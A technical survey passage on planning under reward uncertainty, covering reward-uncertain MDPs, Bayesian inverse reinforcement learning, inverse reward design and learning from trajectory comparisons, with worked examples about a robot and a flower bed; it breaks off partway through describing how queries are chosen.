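# Resolving Reward Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making

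## Stating the problem when the reward function is unknown

An agent faces reward uncertainty when it must plan for a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. Planning methods normally start from a reward function, which gives a number to each thing the agent might do, with higher numbers for better results, and then search for the course of action with the highest total. Under reward uncertainty, the agent has several candidate functions, or a range of them, and cannot tell which is right. Researchers in decision analysis, robotics and machine learning have studied how such an agent should represent what it does not know, what it can learn from people, which questions are worth people's time, and how it should act when it can ask no more. These problems are harder for sequential decisions than for a single choice, because each action changes what the agent can do next and the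 number of possible plans grows very quickly.

### Why nobody writes the whole function down

It is hard for a person to spell out the reward in full because so much goes without saying. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and will probably knock over a vase on the way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase if she thinks of it, but the list of things to avoid has no natural end. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, and the agent may cause major disruption there for a tiny advantage in its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe the designer as having to specify both what to do and what not to do.

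Testing does not close the gap between the reward a designer writes and what she wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot for lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and for keeping off the grass, and it behaves well in the environments she had in mind. Later the robot encounters lava, which Alice's reward was never meant to cover, and it may drive straight in. A reward function with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour in every environment Alice considered, so the robot's good behaviour there is no evidence against such a penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the agent should treat the written reward only as an observation about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environments she wrote it for. Alice's robot should therefore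 be fairly sure how she values dirt and grass but quite unsure how she values lava.

Even with a complete list of outcomes, someone must still assign each one a utility. Decision analysts, who advise people on hard choices, met this problem early. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) studied prenatal testing, where a patient chooses between two tests or none and then decides whether to continue the pregnancy. The model had more than 70 realistic outcomes. The classical way to measure an outcome's utility is the standard gamble, in which the analyst asks whether you would take a pill that cures a given health condition with probability p and otherwise kills you painlessly. The analyst varies p until your answer changes, and that value gives the utility of living with the condition. People find these questions hard, many answer inconsistently,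 and their answers are least reliable near the value the analyst is trying to find. Clinicians often fell back on one "universal" utility function for everybody, which led them to recommend that all women over 35 be tested.

Chajewska and colleagues did not try to find the patient's exact utility function. They treated the patient's utilities as random variables, with a prior distribution that an analyst could estimate from databases of other people's utilities, and asked only the questions they expected to improve the decision. This works because a good decision rarely requires the whole function. As *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out, the utility of an outcome that cannot occur does not affect the choice, and even relevant information may not be worth the effort of obtaining it. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret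 Decision Criterion*, address the same difficulty but use minimax regret, the rule that minimizes the largest possible shortfall.

The other origin of the subject is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour. Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell supplied algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They found that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal, an early example of what is now called the identifiability problem, and they used a heuristic to pick one function from the set. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the whole set and put a probability distribution over it. This brought IRL close to the approach that Chajewska and colleagues had reached through work in medicine.

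### The reward-uncertain MDP

The common language for these problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of acting over time. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function r. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s. A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. An agent that follows a policy from the start state s₀ produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The value of the policy is the total reward it collects on average over the trajectories it might produce:

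$$V^\pi_r=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0,\pi\Big]$$

A second way of writing the value turns out to be more useful. The occupancy measure $x^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the agent, following π, takes action a in state s. Suppose a policy brings a robot onto a certain patch of soil 0.4 times on average and each visit costs 5. The patch then contributes −2 to the value. Adding up such contributions over all states and actions gives

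$$V^\pi_r=\sum_{s,a}x^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the transition function. The reward function does not enter into it.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, keep everything in this model except the reward function. In its place they put a pair (R, ψ). R = {r₁, …, rₙ} is a finite set of reward candidates, the functions the agent considers possible, and ψ is the agent's belief, a probability distribution over those candidates. The full reward-uncertain MDP is the tuple

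$$\langle S, A, T, (R,\psi), s_0\rangle .$$

The agent knows how the world works, but only the person knows the true reward function r\*, which describes what she wants from the agent. Zhang and colleagues also assume that r\* is in R and that the person is certain of her own preferences. These two assumptions simplify the mathematics, but they may well not hold in a real application.

When the agent observes something about the person, such as an answer or a demonstration, it revises its belief by Bayes' rule. Write o for the observation. Then

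$$P(r\mid o)=\frac{P(o\mid r)\,\psi(r)}{\sum_{r'\in R}P(o\mid r')\,\psi(r')}.$$

The term P(o | r) is the response model, the agent's assumption about how a person with reward function r would answer or behave. Observations change the agent's beliefs only through this term. The rule only redistributes probability among the candidates in R, so if R doesn't include the true reward function, no amount of evidence will add it.

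### A yard with a flower bed

In the example used from here on, a robot has one job to do in a yard and four plans for doing it. Plan A cuts across a flower bed. Plans B, C and D go around the bed, and each serves one of three spots in the yard. The robot gives each of four candidate reward functions a probability of 1/4. Under r₁, the bed does not matter and plan A's direct route is very good. Under r₂, r₃ and r₄, the bed matters and the person wants one particular spot served.

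| Plan | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (across the bed) | 10 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −0.5 |
| B (round, first spot) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C (round, second spot) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D (round, third spot) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

If the robot must act on what it knows, it goes round the bed and serves any one of the spots, for an expected value of 0.5. If it knew the true reward function, it would take A under r₁ and the matching plan otherwise, for an average of (10 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 4.0. Knowing the reward function would therefore add 3.5, seven times the expected value of acting without that knowledge.

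Updating on an observation with Bayes' rule can change the robot's choice. Suppose the robot sees the person walk through the yard, and assumes that she steps round the bed with probability 0.9 if she cares about it and 0.3 if she does not. If she steps round it, the probability of r₁ falls from 0.25 to 0.1 and the other three rise to 0.3 each. Plan A is then worth −2.6 and the others 0.6, so the robot still goes round. If she cuts across, the probability of r₁ rises to 0.7 and the other three fall to 0.1 each. Plan A is then worth 5.8, so the robot switches to it and crosses the bed.

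### Planning for the average reward

We can average the table's four rows by hand, but a realistic MDP has too many policies for that, since their number grows exponentially with the number of states. The agent can avoid evaluating each policy under each candidate by averaging the reward functions first and then planning once, as if the average were the true reward function. Chajewska and colleagues already called the corresponding fact for decision trees well known, and Ramachandran and Amir proved it for MDPs.

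Define the mean reward as $\bar r(s,a)=\sum_{r\in R}\psi(r)\,r(s,a)$. The claim is that, if the agent will learn nothing more about the reward, the best policy under the belief ψ is the best policy for $\bar r$. For any fixed policy π,

$$\sum_{r}\psi(r)\,V^\pi_r=\sum_{r}\psi(r)\sum_{s,a}x^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}x^\pi(s,a)\sum_{r}\psi(r)\,r(s,a)=V^\pi_{\bar r}.$$

The first step writes the value in terms of the occupancy measure. The second swaps the order of the sums, which is valid because $x^\pi$ does not depend on which candidate reward function is true. The last step uses the definition of the mean reward $\bar r$. Each policy's expected value under the belief therefore equals its value under $\bar r$, so the same policy maximises both.

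Ramachandran and Amir reach the same conclusion for a discounted infinite horizon, where later rewards count for less. They write the values of all states as a matrix times the reward vector, which shows that the values are linear in the rewards. They phrase the theorem in terms of loss, the gap between a policy's value and the best achievable value, and state it for every norm of the vector of losses across states. Their proof does not support this for every norm, because an expectation can be moved inside a sum of losses but not, for instance, inside their maximum. With a single start state, as here, the choice of norm makes no difference.

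An agent with a thousand candidate reward functions therefore solves one planning problem instead of a thousand. Zhang and colleagues solve it with a linear program that maximises $\sum x(s,a)\,\bar r(s,a)$ over all non-negative occupancy measures in which the expected visits to each state equal the expected arrivals, counting the start as one arrival.

The resulting policy can be one that is best under none of the candidates. For example, if the yard had a fifth plan worth 1 under every candidate, that plan would beat the other four on average. The policy also isn't cautious. If r₂, r₃ and r₄ stay equally likely, the robot crosses the bed as soon as the probability of r₁ passes 7/22, or about 0.32, even though it still thinks the person probably minds. Likewise, in Alice's lava example, if the robot's belief about the reward for lava is spread evenly around zero, the mean is zero and the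 optimal policy for the mean drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine their inferred belief with risk-averse planning, which steers the robot away from terrain whose reward it cannot judge. The theorem is about expected value, so a designer who also cares about bad cases needs another criterion.

### Where the result stops holding

The proof needs an occupancy measure that does not depend on which candidate reward function is true. This fails when the agent can still learn about the reward, because a policy that waits for an answer and reacts to it will visit different states under r₁ than under r₂, and the sums can no longer be swapped. Suppose the robot in the yard can give up 1 unit of reward to learn the true reward function before it sets off. Asking first gives 4.0 − 1 = 3.0 on average, against 0.5 for going round at once. A planner that works only with the mean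 reward would never ask, because in its model asking loses 1 and changes nothing else. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues) states that the policy with the highest expected value under the current belief is the best the agent can do if its knowledge stays fixed from then on. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the opposite case, a game in which human and robot both earn the human's reward but only the human knows it at the start. Good play by the robot includes active learning. The mean-reward result still applies after the last answer, when the agent can plan for the mean reward under its final belief.

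The result also fails, for a different reason, when the dynamics are uncertain. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, use an example with two states and a single action. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every period it begins in the first state. It stays there with an unknown probability X, and otherwise moves permanently to the second state, which gives no reward. With discount factor γ, the value is 1 + γX + γ²X² + …, or 1/(1 − γX), which is not linear in X. If X is uniform between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, averaging the value over X gives about 2.56, while using the average X = 0.5 gives about 1.82. The two differ because the loop in the first state introduces higher powers of X, and the average of a square is not the square of the average. Consistent with this, Cohn and colleagues find that when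 the dynamics are unknown, planning for the average model is exact in domains without cycles and approximate in domains with them, though the approximation was good in their small tests.

The computation also gets harder. Finding the best policy for an average over several fixed but unknown transition models is NP-hard, as Benyamine and colleagues report from earlier work, so a method that is fast on every large case is unlikely to exist. The best policy may also need memory, because the transitions an agent has seen are evidence about which model is true. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) acknowledges that policies with memory can in principle beat those that use only the current state, but in its experiments the existing algorithms for policies with memory did worse than its own memoryless ones. If the agent's beliefs about reward and dynamics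 are independent and it can learn nothing more about the reward, it can still average the reward but not the dynamics.

### What a designer has to settle

The designer first chooses how to represent the agent's belief about the reward function. A finite list of candidates, as in Zhang and colleagues, allows exact sums but omits any reward function the designer didn't think of. Chajewska and colleagues instead used a continuous distribution over utilities, which includes more possibilities but generally requires estimating averages from samples. The designer then chooses what the agent will learn from, whether demonstrations, comparisons between trajectories or a written reward function, and each of these needs its own response model.

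If the agent may ask questions, it needs a way to rank them and a rule for when to stop. The usual measure for ranking is the expected value of information (EVOI), the expected gain in achieved value from hearing the answer before choosing a policy. Chajewska and colleagues stop when the expected loss from the current recommendation falls below a threshold, and Cohn and colleagues ask a question only if its expected gain exceeds its cost. The last step is to check whether the data could ever single out the right reward function and whether the person answers as the response model assumes. Zhang and colleagues assume in their experiments that the response model is correct, and leave the confusion that a wrong model of the operator could cause to future work.

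## Inferring the reward from demonstrations

A person who cannot write down her reward function can still let an agent watch her act. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses her actions to infer a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Most later researchers keep the same model of how a person's actions depend on her reward function, and look for ways to do the inference with less computation.

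### From actions to a belief

The agent starts with a record of pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (sₖ, aₖ), each giving a state the expert was in and the action she took there. Ramachandran and Amir assume that she is trying to maximise her total reward, rather than exploring, and that her policy does not change over time. Under these assumptions, the pairs are independent given the reward function, so the probability of the record is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions.

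To score a single action, they use its optimal Q-value. Q\*ᵣ(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally under r from then on. The probability of an action grows exponentially with this value:

$$P(a\mid s,r)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*_r(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q^*_r(s,a')}}$$

This form is known in physics as the Boltzmann distribution. The rationality parameter α expresses how reliably the expert picks good actions. At α = 0 she acts at random, and when α is large she almost always takes the best action. Only differences between Q-values matter. If one action's Q-value is 1 higher than another's, she is e^α times as likely to take it, or about seven times for α = 2. Because Q-values include future rewards, a single action can be evidence about rewards many steps away.

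Suppose the robot in the yard watches the owner follow plan B. It assumes she chooses among the four plans with probability proportional to exp(0.5 × value), and it gives each candidate a prior probability of 1/4.

| Candidate | Weight of B | Total weight of all four plans | Probability of B | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1 | 151.4 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| r₂ | 2.72 | 4.85 | 0.560 | 0.572 |
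| r₃ | 1 | 4.85 | 0.206 | 0.211 |
| r₄ | 1 | 4.85 | 0.206 | 0.211 |

The first candidate is now very unlikely, because an owner with that reward function would have given up 10 by not cutting across the bed. The third and fourth remain plausible because under each of them B earns her only 2 less than the best plan, and the model allows for mistakes of that size. Plan B now has an average reward of 1.14, compared with 0.42 each for C and D and −3.9 for A, so the robot follows B too.

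The example applies the likelihood to whole plans to keep the arithmetic short. Ramachandran and Amir apply it to single actions, so a twenty-step walk would contribute twenty factors, each comparing the moves available to the owner at that step.

The posterior depends heavily on the rationality parameter. If the parameter were 2 instead of 0.5, the posterior probability of r₂ would be 0.965. If it were 0.1, that probability would be only 0.313, and r₁ would keep a probability of 0.174. The agent usually has to assume a value for the parameter, and people may err in ways that no value describes.

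The denominator also matters. Ramachandran and Amir fold it into an overall constant when they write the posterior, although it changes with the reward function. Without it, r₁ would end up at 0.175, the same as r₃ and r₄, because B is worth 0 under all three. The robot would ignore the 10 that the owner passed up. Later versions of the model keep the denominator.

### Choosing a prior

A few demonstrations leave most states unvisited, so the belief about rewards in those states depends largely on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution between −Rmax and Rmax for an agent that knows nothing about the task. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they prefer a Gaussian or Laplace distribution centred on zero. For a task with a few goals, they use a Beta distribution with one peak at low rewards and another at high ones.

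All of these priors treat the rewards of different states as independent. In adventure games, where an agent searches a dungeon for treasure, neighbouring states often have related rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it makes no difference whether the door is locked. Ramachandran and Amir encoded this relationship with an Ising prior, based on a physics model of magnets, and recovered the rewards more accurately than with uniform or Gaussian priors.

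Ramachandran and Amir also show that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm is a special case of their approach. If the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, that algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior. But the posterior typically has several peaks, and the highest one may represent it badly. Ramachandran and Amir therefore use the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error and is what the agent needs for planning.

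### PolicyWalk and its cost

There is no simple formula for the posterior mean, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each reward function about as often as its posterior probability warrants. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward vectors, each with one number per state:

1. Pick a starting vector r at random and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration, which evaluates a policy, improves it and repeats until no action does better.
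2. Pick a neighbouring vector r̃ and compute the Q-values of π under it.
3. If some action now beats the one π prescribes, π is no longer optimal. Run policy iteration again, starting from π.
4. Move to r̃ with probability min(1, P(r̃ | O)/P(r | O)), where O is the record of demonstrations. Otherwise stay at r. Return to step 2.

Step 4 uses only a ratio, so the agent never has to compute the posterior's normalising constant. The likelihood takes the most computation because it contains optimal Q-values, which the agent finds by solving an MDP for each reward vector it evaluates. Starting from the old policy speeds this up, since a small change in the rewards usually changes the policy only slightly, but the sampler may still need many thousands of steps.

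Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior and N states, the walk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps, provided that Rmax shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They consider this condition harmless because one can scale the rewards back up afterwards. With α fixed, however, smaller rewards make the same demonstrations weaker evidence. Under the bounds in their proof, the log-likelihood can vary by at most a constant across the permitted reward functions. The guarantee therefore covers only posteriors within a constant factor of the uniform prior, and does not establish how fast the walk converges when the evidence is strong.

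Their experiments used random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two simulated experts. One had learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the optimal policy, while the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both, Bayesian IRL came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. In a 16-state MDP, the sampled rewards also closely matched the reward functions that had produced the same expert trajectory. Neither expert made mistakes in quite the way the Boltzmann model assumes, so the method tolerated some mismatch. Because both experts were programs, the experiments did not test how well the method infers rewards from human behavior.

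### A written reward as evidence

To treat a written reward as evidence, the agent needs a response model for the designer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues supply one in *Inverse Reward Design*. They describe each trajectory by feature counts, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and take the reward to be a weighted sum of them. The designer has true weights w and writes down proxy weights w̃ while thinking of a training environment. Let φ̃(w̃) be the average feature counts of a robot that optimises the proxy there. Then

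$$P(\tilde w\mid w)=\frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi(\tilde w)}}{\int e^{\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi(v)}\,dv}.$$

A designer is likely to write a given proxy if it produces behaviour in the training environment that scores well under her true weights. β plays the same role as α above and represents how good she is at designing rewards.

This explains why Alice's robot should stay unsure about lava. Her training environment has no lava, so the lava count is zero whatever proxy she writes. The likelihood multiplies the weight on lava by zero in the numerator and throughout the denominator, so it doesn't depend on that weight. If the prior treats the weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior.

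The integral in the denominator runs over every proxy the designer might have written, and each one requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the integral either by sampling a finite set of proxies or by reducing the problem to IRL. In the second case, the robot computes how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and infers the reward from those demonstrations.

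"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a gridworld whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass and whose test maps were 5% lava, and measured how often the robot entered lava. In the easier conditions, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, or two sensors that agreed in training and disagreed on lava. In the harder ones, it saw only 50 noisy numbers per cell, and the designer had built no lava detector. A robot that took the written reward literally often entered lava. A robot that used the posterior and planned cautiously reliably avoided lava in the easier conditions, and it also did well in the harder condition where the reward was fitted directly to the raw numbers. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

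Caution has to come from the planner, since planning for the mean reward would discard the uncertainty. The robot draws a set of weights wᵢ from the posterior and chooses the trajectory

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_\xi\sum_{s\in\xi}\min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(s),$$

where φ(s) holds the features of cell s. In each cell it assumes the worst reward that any sample gives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried taking the worst sample for the trajectory as a whole, but this was much less robust. They suspect that it fails because a single sample must then be pessimistic about every terrain at once.

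Worst-case planning also depends on which outcome is assigned zero reward. Suppose action 1's reward is 5 higher than action 2's in one sampled reward function and 1 lower in another. If action 2 is set to zero, the worst case for action 1 is −1, so the robot picks action 2. If action 1 is set to zero, the worst case for action 2 is −5, so the robot picks action 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by assigning zero reward to the average feature counts from training, which makes a robot that is uncertain about the reward try to behave as it did in training. They chose this planner after comparing the options in the easier Lavaland conditions, so the main results partly reflect a choice made for that test.

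A robot that plans this way also avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would solve this. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the agent ask the designer to compare reward functions and updated the posterior after each answer. This substantially outperformed the original method in test environments.

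### Making inference cheaper

The main obstacle for Bayesian IRL has been the planning problem inside every sample. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by running the calculation backwards. Getting from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but getting from Q-values to rewards takes one line of arithmetic:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

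Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes a set of Q-values and computes the reward function that would make them optimal. It then checks the rewards against the prior and the Q-values against the demonstrations. If the maximum is replaced by a smooth approximation, the calculation also has a gradient. ValueWalk can then use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient to make long moves to other probable points, where PolicyWalk takes short random steps. Bajgar and colleagues measured the seconds each method needed per effective sample, meaning a sample worth as much as one independent draw:

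| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, ValueWalk is about 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. The better sampler accounts for a factor of 13 and the reversed calculation for a further factor of 24. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two methods' posteriors on the smallest grid and found no significant difference.

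ValueWalk also handles continuous states, but slowly. On three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, training took between 2 and 19 hours. AVRIL, a method from Chan and van der Schaar (2021), took one to five minutes. AVRIL uses variational inference, which approximates the posterior with the closest match from a simple family of distributions. But it keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values, which makes its distribution over rewards far too narrow. In a 3×3 grid with a reward of 10 at the goal and −30 at a hazard, this distribution gave both true values extremely low probability. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that AVRIL's uncertainty was too unreliable for active learning, so the paper's experiments used MCMC and ran the sampler from scratch after each new demonstration.

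*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) combines the two ideas. Its method, QVIRL, fits a joint Gaussian distribution over the Q-values and derives the belief about rewards from it. The maximum in the formula above is not Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates it by a Gaussian with a similar mean and variance. In tests on 100 random gridworlds of 64 states, each with five short demonstrations, the true reward lay inside each method's 90% interval for 90.1% of states with QVIRL, 88.8% with ValueWalk and 52.1% with AVRIL. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100, planning for the mean reward scored 70.8 with QVIRL, 75.4 with ValueWalk and −22.2 with AVRIL.

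QVIRL estimates the bad cases less well. When Bajgar and colleagues planned for the worst tenth of cases instead of the mean, the return in those cases, measured under ValueWalk's posterior, rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, while the average return fell from 106.4 to 89.6. A designer who wants the kind of caution used in Lavaland would gain little here from planning with QVIRL.

QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels and 20 demonstrations. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that gives no posterior. Nobody has a reference posterior for problems of this size, so these scores show that QVIRL can act well, but not that its uncertainty estimates are accurate. In continuous environments, the balance between prior and evidence also depends on a weight the designer must set. The gridworld and Atari experts were programs that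 followed the Boltzmann model, so the tests favoured a method that assumes it.

Other work changes who or what the agent learns from. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, pool demonstrations from people with different rewards and infer the number of groups. On a 100-state grid, their sampler sorted 20 trajectories from two simulated types perfectly in 134 seconds. The recovered reward weights were much less accurate. After scaling to length 1, their average distance from the true weights was 1.355, close to the 1.41 between perpendicular vectors. With three types, the sorting was also far from perfect because the types often behaved alike. Each likelihood still required planning, and spreading the work over eight processors made it 4.8 times as fast but ruined the sorting. *Inference of Altruism and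 Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) extends Bayesian IRL to groups, inferring both each agent's own reward and its altruism. *MAVRL* (2026) combines several types of human feedback and trains a neural network to approximate the posterior.

### What the person does not know to show

Faster inference lets an agent learn more from the demonstrations it has, but it does not make them more relevant. The person does not know what the agent is uncertain about, so she has no reason to choose actions that would resolve that uncertainty. After the owner walks along B once, learning the true reward function would still be worth 0.91 to the robot in the yard. If she takes the same route the next day, the probability of r₂ rises to 0.787 and the value of learning the true reward function falls to 0.43. The robot could spend days watching her to learn what she could tell it directly.

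Demonstrations also cover only the states a competent person visits. In the QVIRL gridworlds, five demonstrations of five steps reach at most 25 of the 64 states. In the 3×3 grid, the expert never stepped on the hazard, so methods that did not know the dynamics learned nothing about it. An agent that knows the dynamics can infer from the expert's detour that the square is bad, but a mild hazard and a terrible one may produce the same detour. Some rewards cannot be distinguished by any demonstration. An agent can also request a demonstration that starts from a state it chooses, and Bajgar and colleagues found that this worked much better in the lunar-landing task than picking the starting state at random.

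A demonstration shows what the expert thinks is best, but not how she would rank the other options. An agent needs that ranking when the best plan is blocked or when conditions change. Mindermann and colleagues cite this as an advantage of comparisons, because the agent can ask her to compare two courses of action that she would never choose herself.

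## Learning from comparisons of short trajectories

People who can't control a robot well enough to demonstrate a task can often still judge which of two attempts is better. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) introduced a method that learns from such judgments. The agent shows a person two short trajectories, the person picks the one closer to the behaviour they want, and the agent updates its belief over policies by Bayes' rule. Most other methods for learning from comparisons maintain a belief over reward functions instead.

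### The query and the answer

A trajectory preference query is a pair of trajectories, ξᵢ and ξⱼ, that start in the same state and last K steps. K is much smaller than the length of a full episode, so the person judges snippets instead of complete solutions. The trajectories share a starting state because the person might otherwise prefer one for its easier start rather than for what the agent did. In their 2017 survey of preference-based reinforcement learning, Wirth et al. knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between trajectories with different starting states. The agent produces both trajectories itself, so it needs a simulator that can start in any state and follow any policy.

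Wilson and colleagues assume that the person has a target policy in mind, with unknown parameters θ\*, and prefers the run that looks more like it. They measure the distance between two runs by adding up, step by step, how far apart the states are and how far apart the actions are:

$$f(\xi,\xi')=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big(\lVert s_t-s'_t\rVert+\lVert a_t-a'_t\rVert\big)$$

The target policy can produce many different runs from the same start, because both the policy and the world may be random. The distance from a run to the policy is therefore an average over those possible runs, written ξ\*:

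$$d(\xi,\theta^*)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(\xi,\xi^*)\big]$$

A perfectly reliable person would always pick the run with the smaller d. To allow for mistakes, the model adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the difference between the two distances. The probability that she prefers ξᵢ, written y = 1, is then

$$P(y=1\mid \xi_i,\xi_j,\theta^*)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_j,\theta^*)-d(\xi_i,\theta^*)}{\sigma}\right),$$

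where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Statisticians call this a probit model. If the two runs are equally far from the target, she picks either with probability 0.5. If ξᵢ is closer by σ, she picks it with probability 0.84, and if it is closer by 2σ, with probability 0.98.

Suppose the robot in the yard assigns probability 1/4 to each of its four plans being the target. Plan A is at distance 2 from each of the others, which are at distance 1 from one another. Let σ be 1. The robot shows the owner A and B, and she picks B.

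| Target plan | Distance to A | Distance to B | Probability of picking B | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.977 | 0.364 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.314 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.314 |

Her answer nearly rules out A. It also raises the probability of C and D, which she never saw, because they resemble B.

This inference depends entirely on the distance function. Wirth et al. note in their survey that a meaningful distance is hard to define in many domains, especially when states have many dimensions or are not numerical. Even with numerical states, a sum that mixes angles, speeds and torques gives more weight to whichever quantity has the largest values, so changing the units can change the predicted answer.

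The averaging can also cause problems. Suppose the target policy passes an obstacle one metre to the left half the time and one metre to the right otherwise. At the obstacle, a run on the left is 0 metres from half of the target's runs and 2 metres from the rest, an average of 1 metre. A run that hits the obstacle is 1 metre from all of them, so its average is also 1 metre, and the model predicts that the person will be indifferent between the two positions.

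### A belief over policies

In the experiments, a policy chooses actions with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{e^{\phi(s)\cdot\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\phi(s)\cdot\theta_b}},$$

where φ(s) is a list of features of the state and θₐ holds the weights for action a. The prior over θ is a Gaussian centred on zero, with variance 2 for each parameter and no correlation between them. Large weights make a policy choose almost deterministically, so the prior favours policies that leave some chance for every action.

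After a set D of queries and answers, the posterior is

$$P(\theta\mid D)\propto P(\theta)\prod_{(\xi_i,\xi_j,y)\in D}\Phi(z)^{y}\,\big(1-\Phi(z)\big)^{1-y},\qquad z=\frac{d(\xi_j,\theta)-d(\xi_i,\theta)}{\sigma}.$$

Each answer contributes one factor, the probability that a person with target θ would have given it. The posterior has no simple closed form, so Wilson and colleagues draw samples from it with Hybrid Monte Carlo, an earlier name for the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo used in ValueWalk. The sampler needs to know how the posterior changes with θ, and the difficult part is the change in the distance d. It works out to

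$$\frac{\partial d(\xi,\theta)}{\partial\theta}=\mathbb{E}\Big[f(\xi,\xi^*)\sum_{k}\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log\pi(a_k\mid s_k,\theta)\Big],$$

where the states and actions in the sum are those of ξ\*. The transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on θ. The agent estimates the average by simulating a number of runs under θ and weighting each by its distance from ξ. If an action is common in the distant runs, making it more likely increases d. (Wilson and colleagues print a minus sign before this average, which does not follow from their definition of d.)

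Unlike PolicyWalk, Wilson and colleagues' sampler never has to plan. It only simulates the policy it is testing, which is an advantage of putting the belief on policies. To act, the agent samples many policies and follows the one with the highest posterior probability density.

### Two ways to choose the runs

The agent could show the person any pair of runs from any start state, but most pairs would teach it little. Wilson and colleagues first narrow the choice with a distribution over start states, which the designer can use to exclude useless states, such as those in which a bicycle has already crashed. They then propose two rules for choosing among the remaining pairs.

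Query by Disagreement adapts an older technique for training classifiers, in which a learner asks for a label only when two plausible classifiers disagree. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a start state, and draw two policies from the current posterior.
2. Simulate runs of both policies from that state and estimate the average distance between them.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, show the person one run from each policy. Otherwise return to step 1.
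4. If no pair passes after a set number of tries, use the pair with the largest distance so far.

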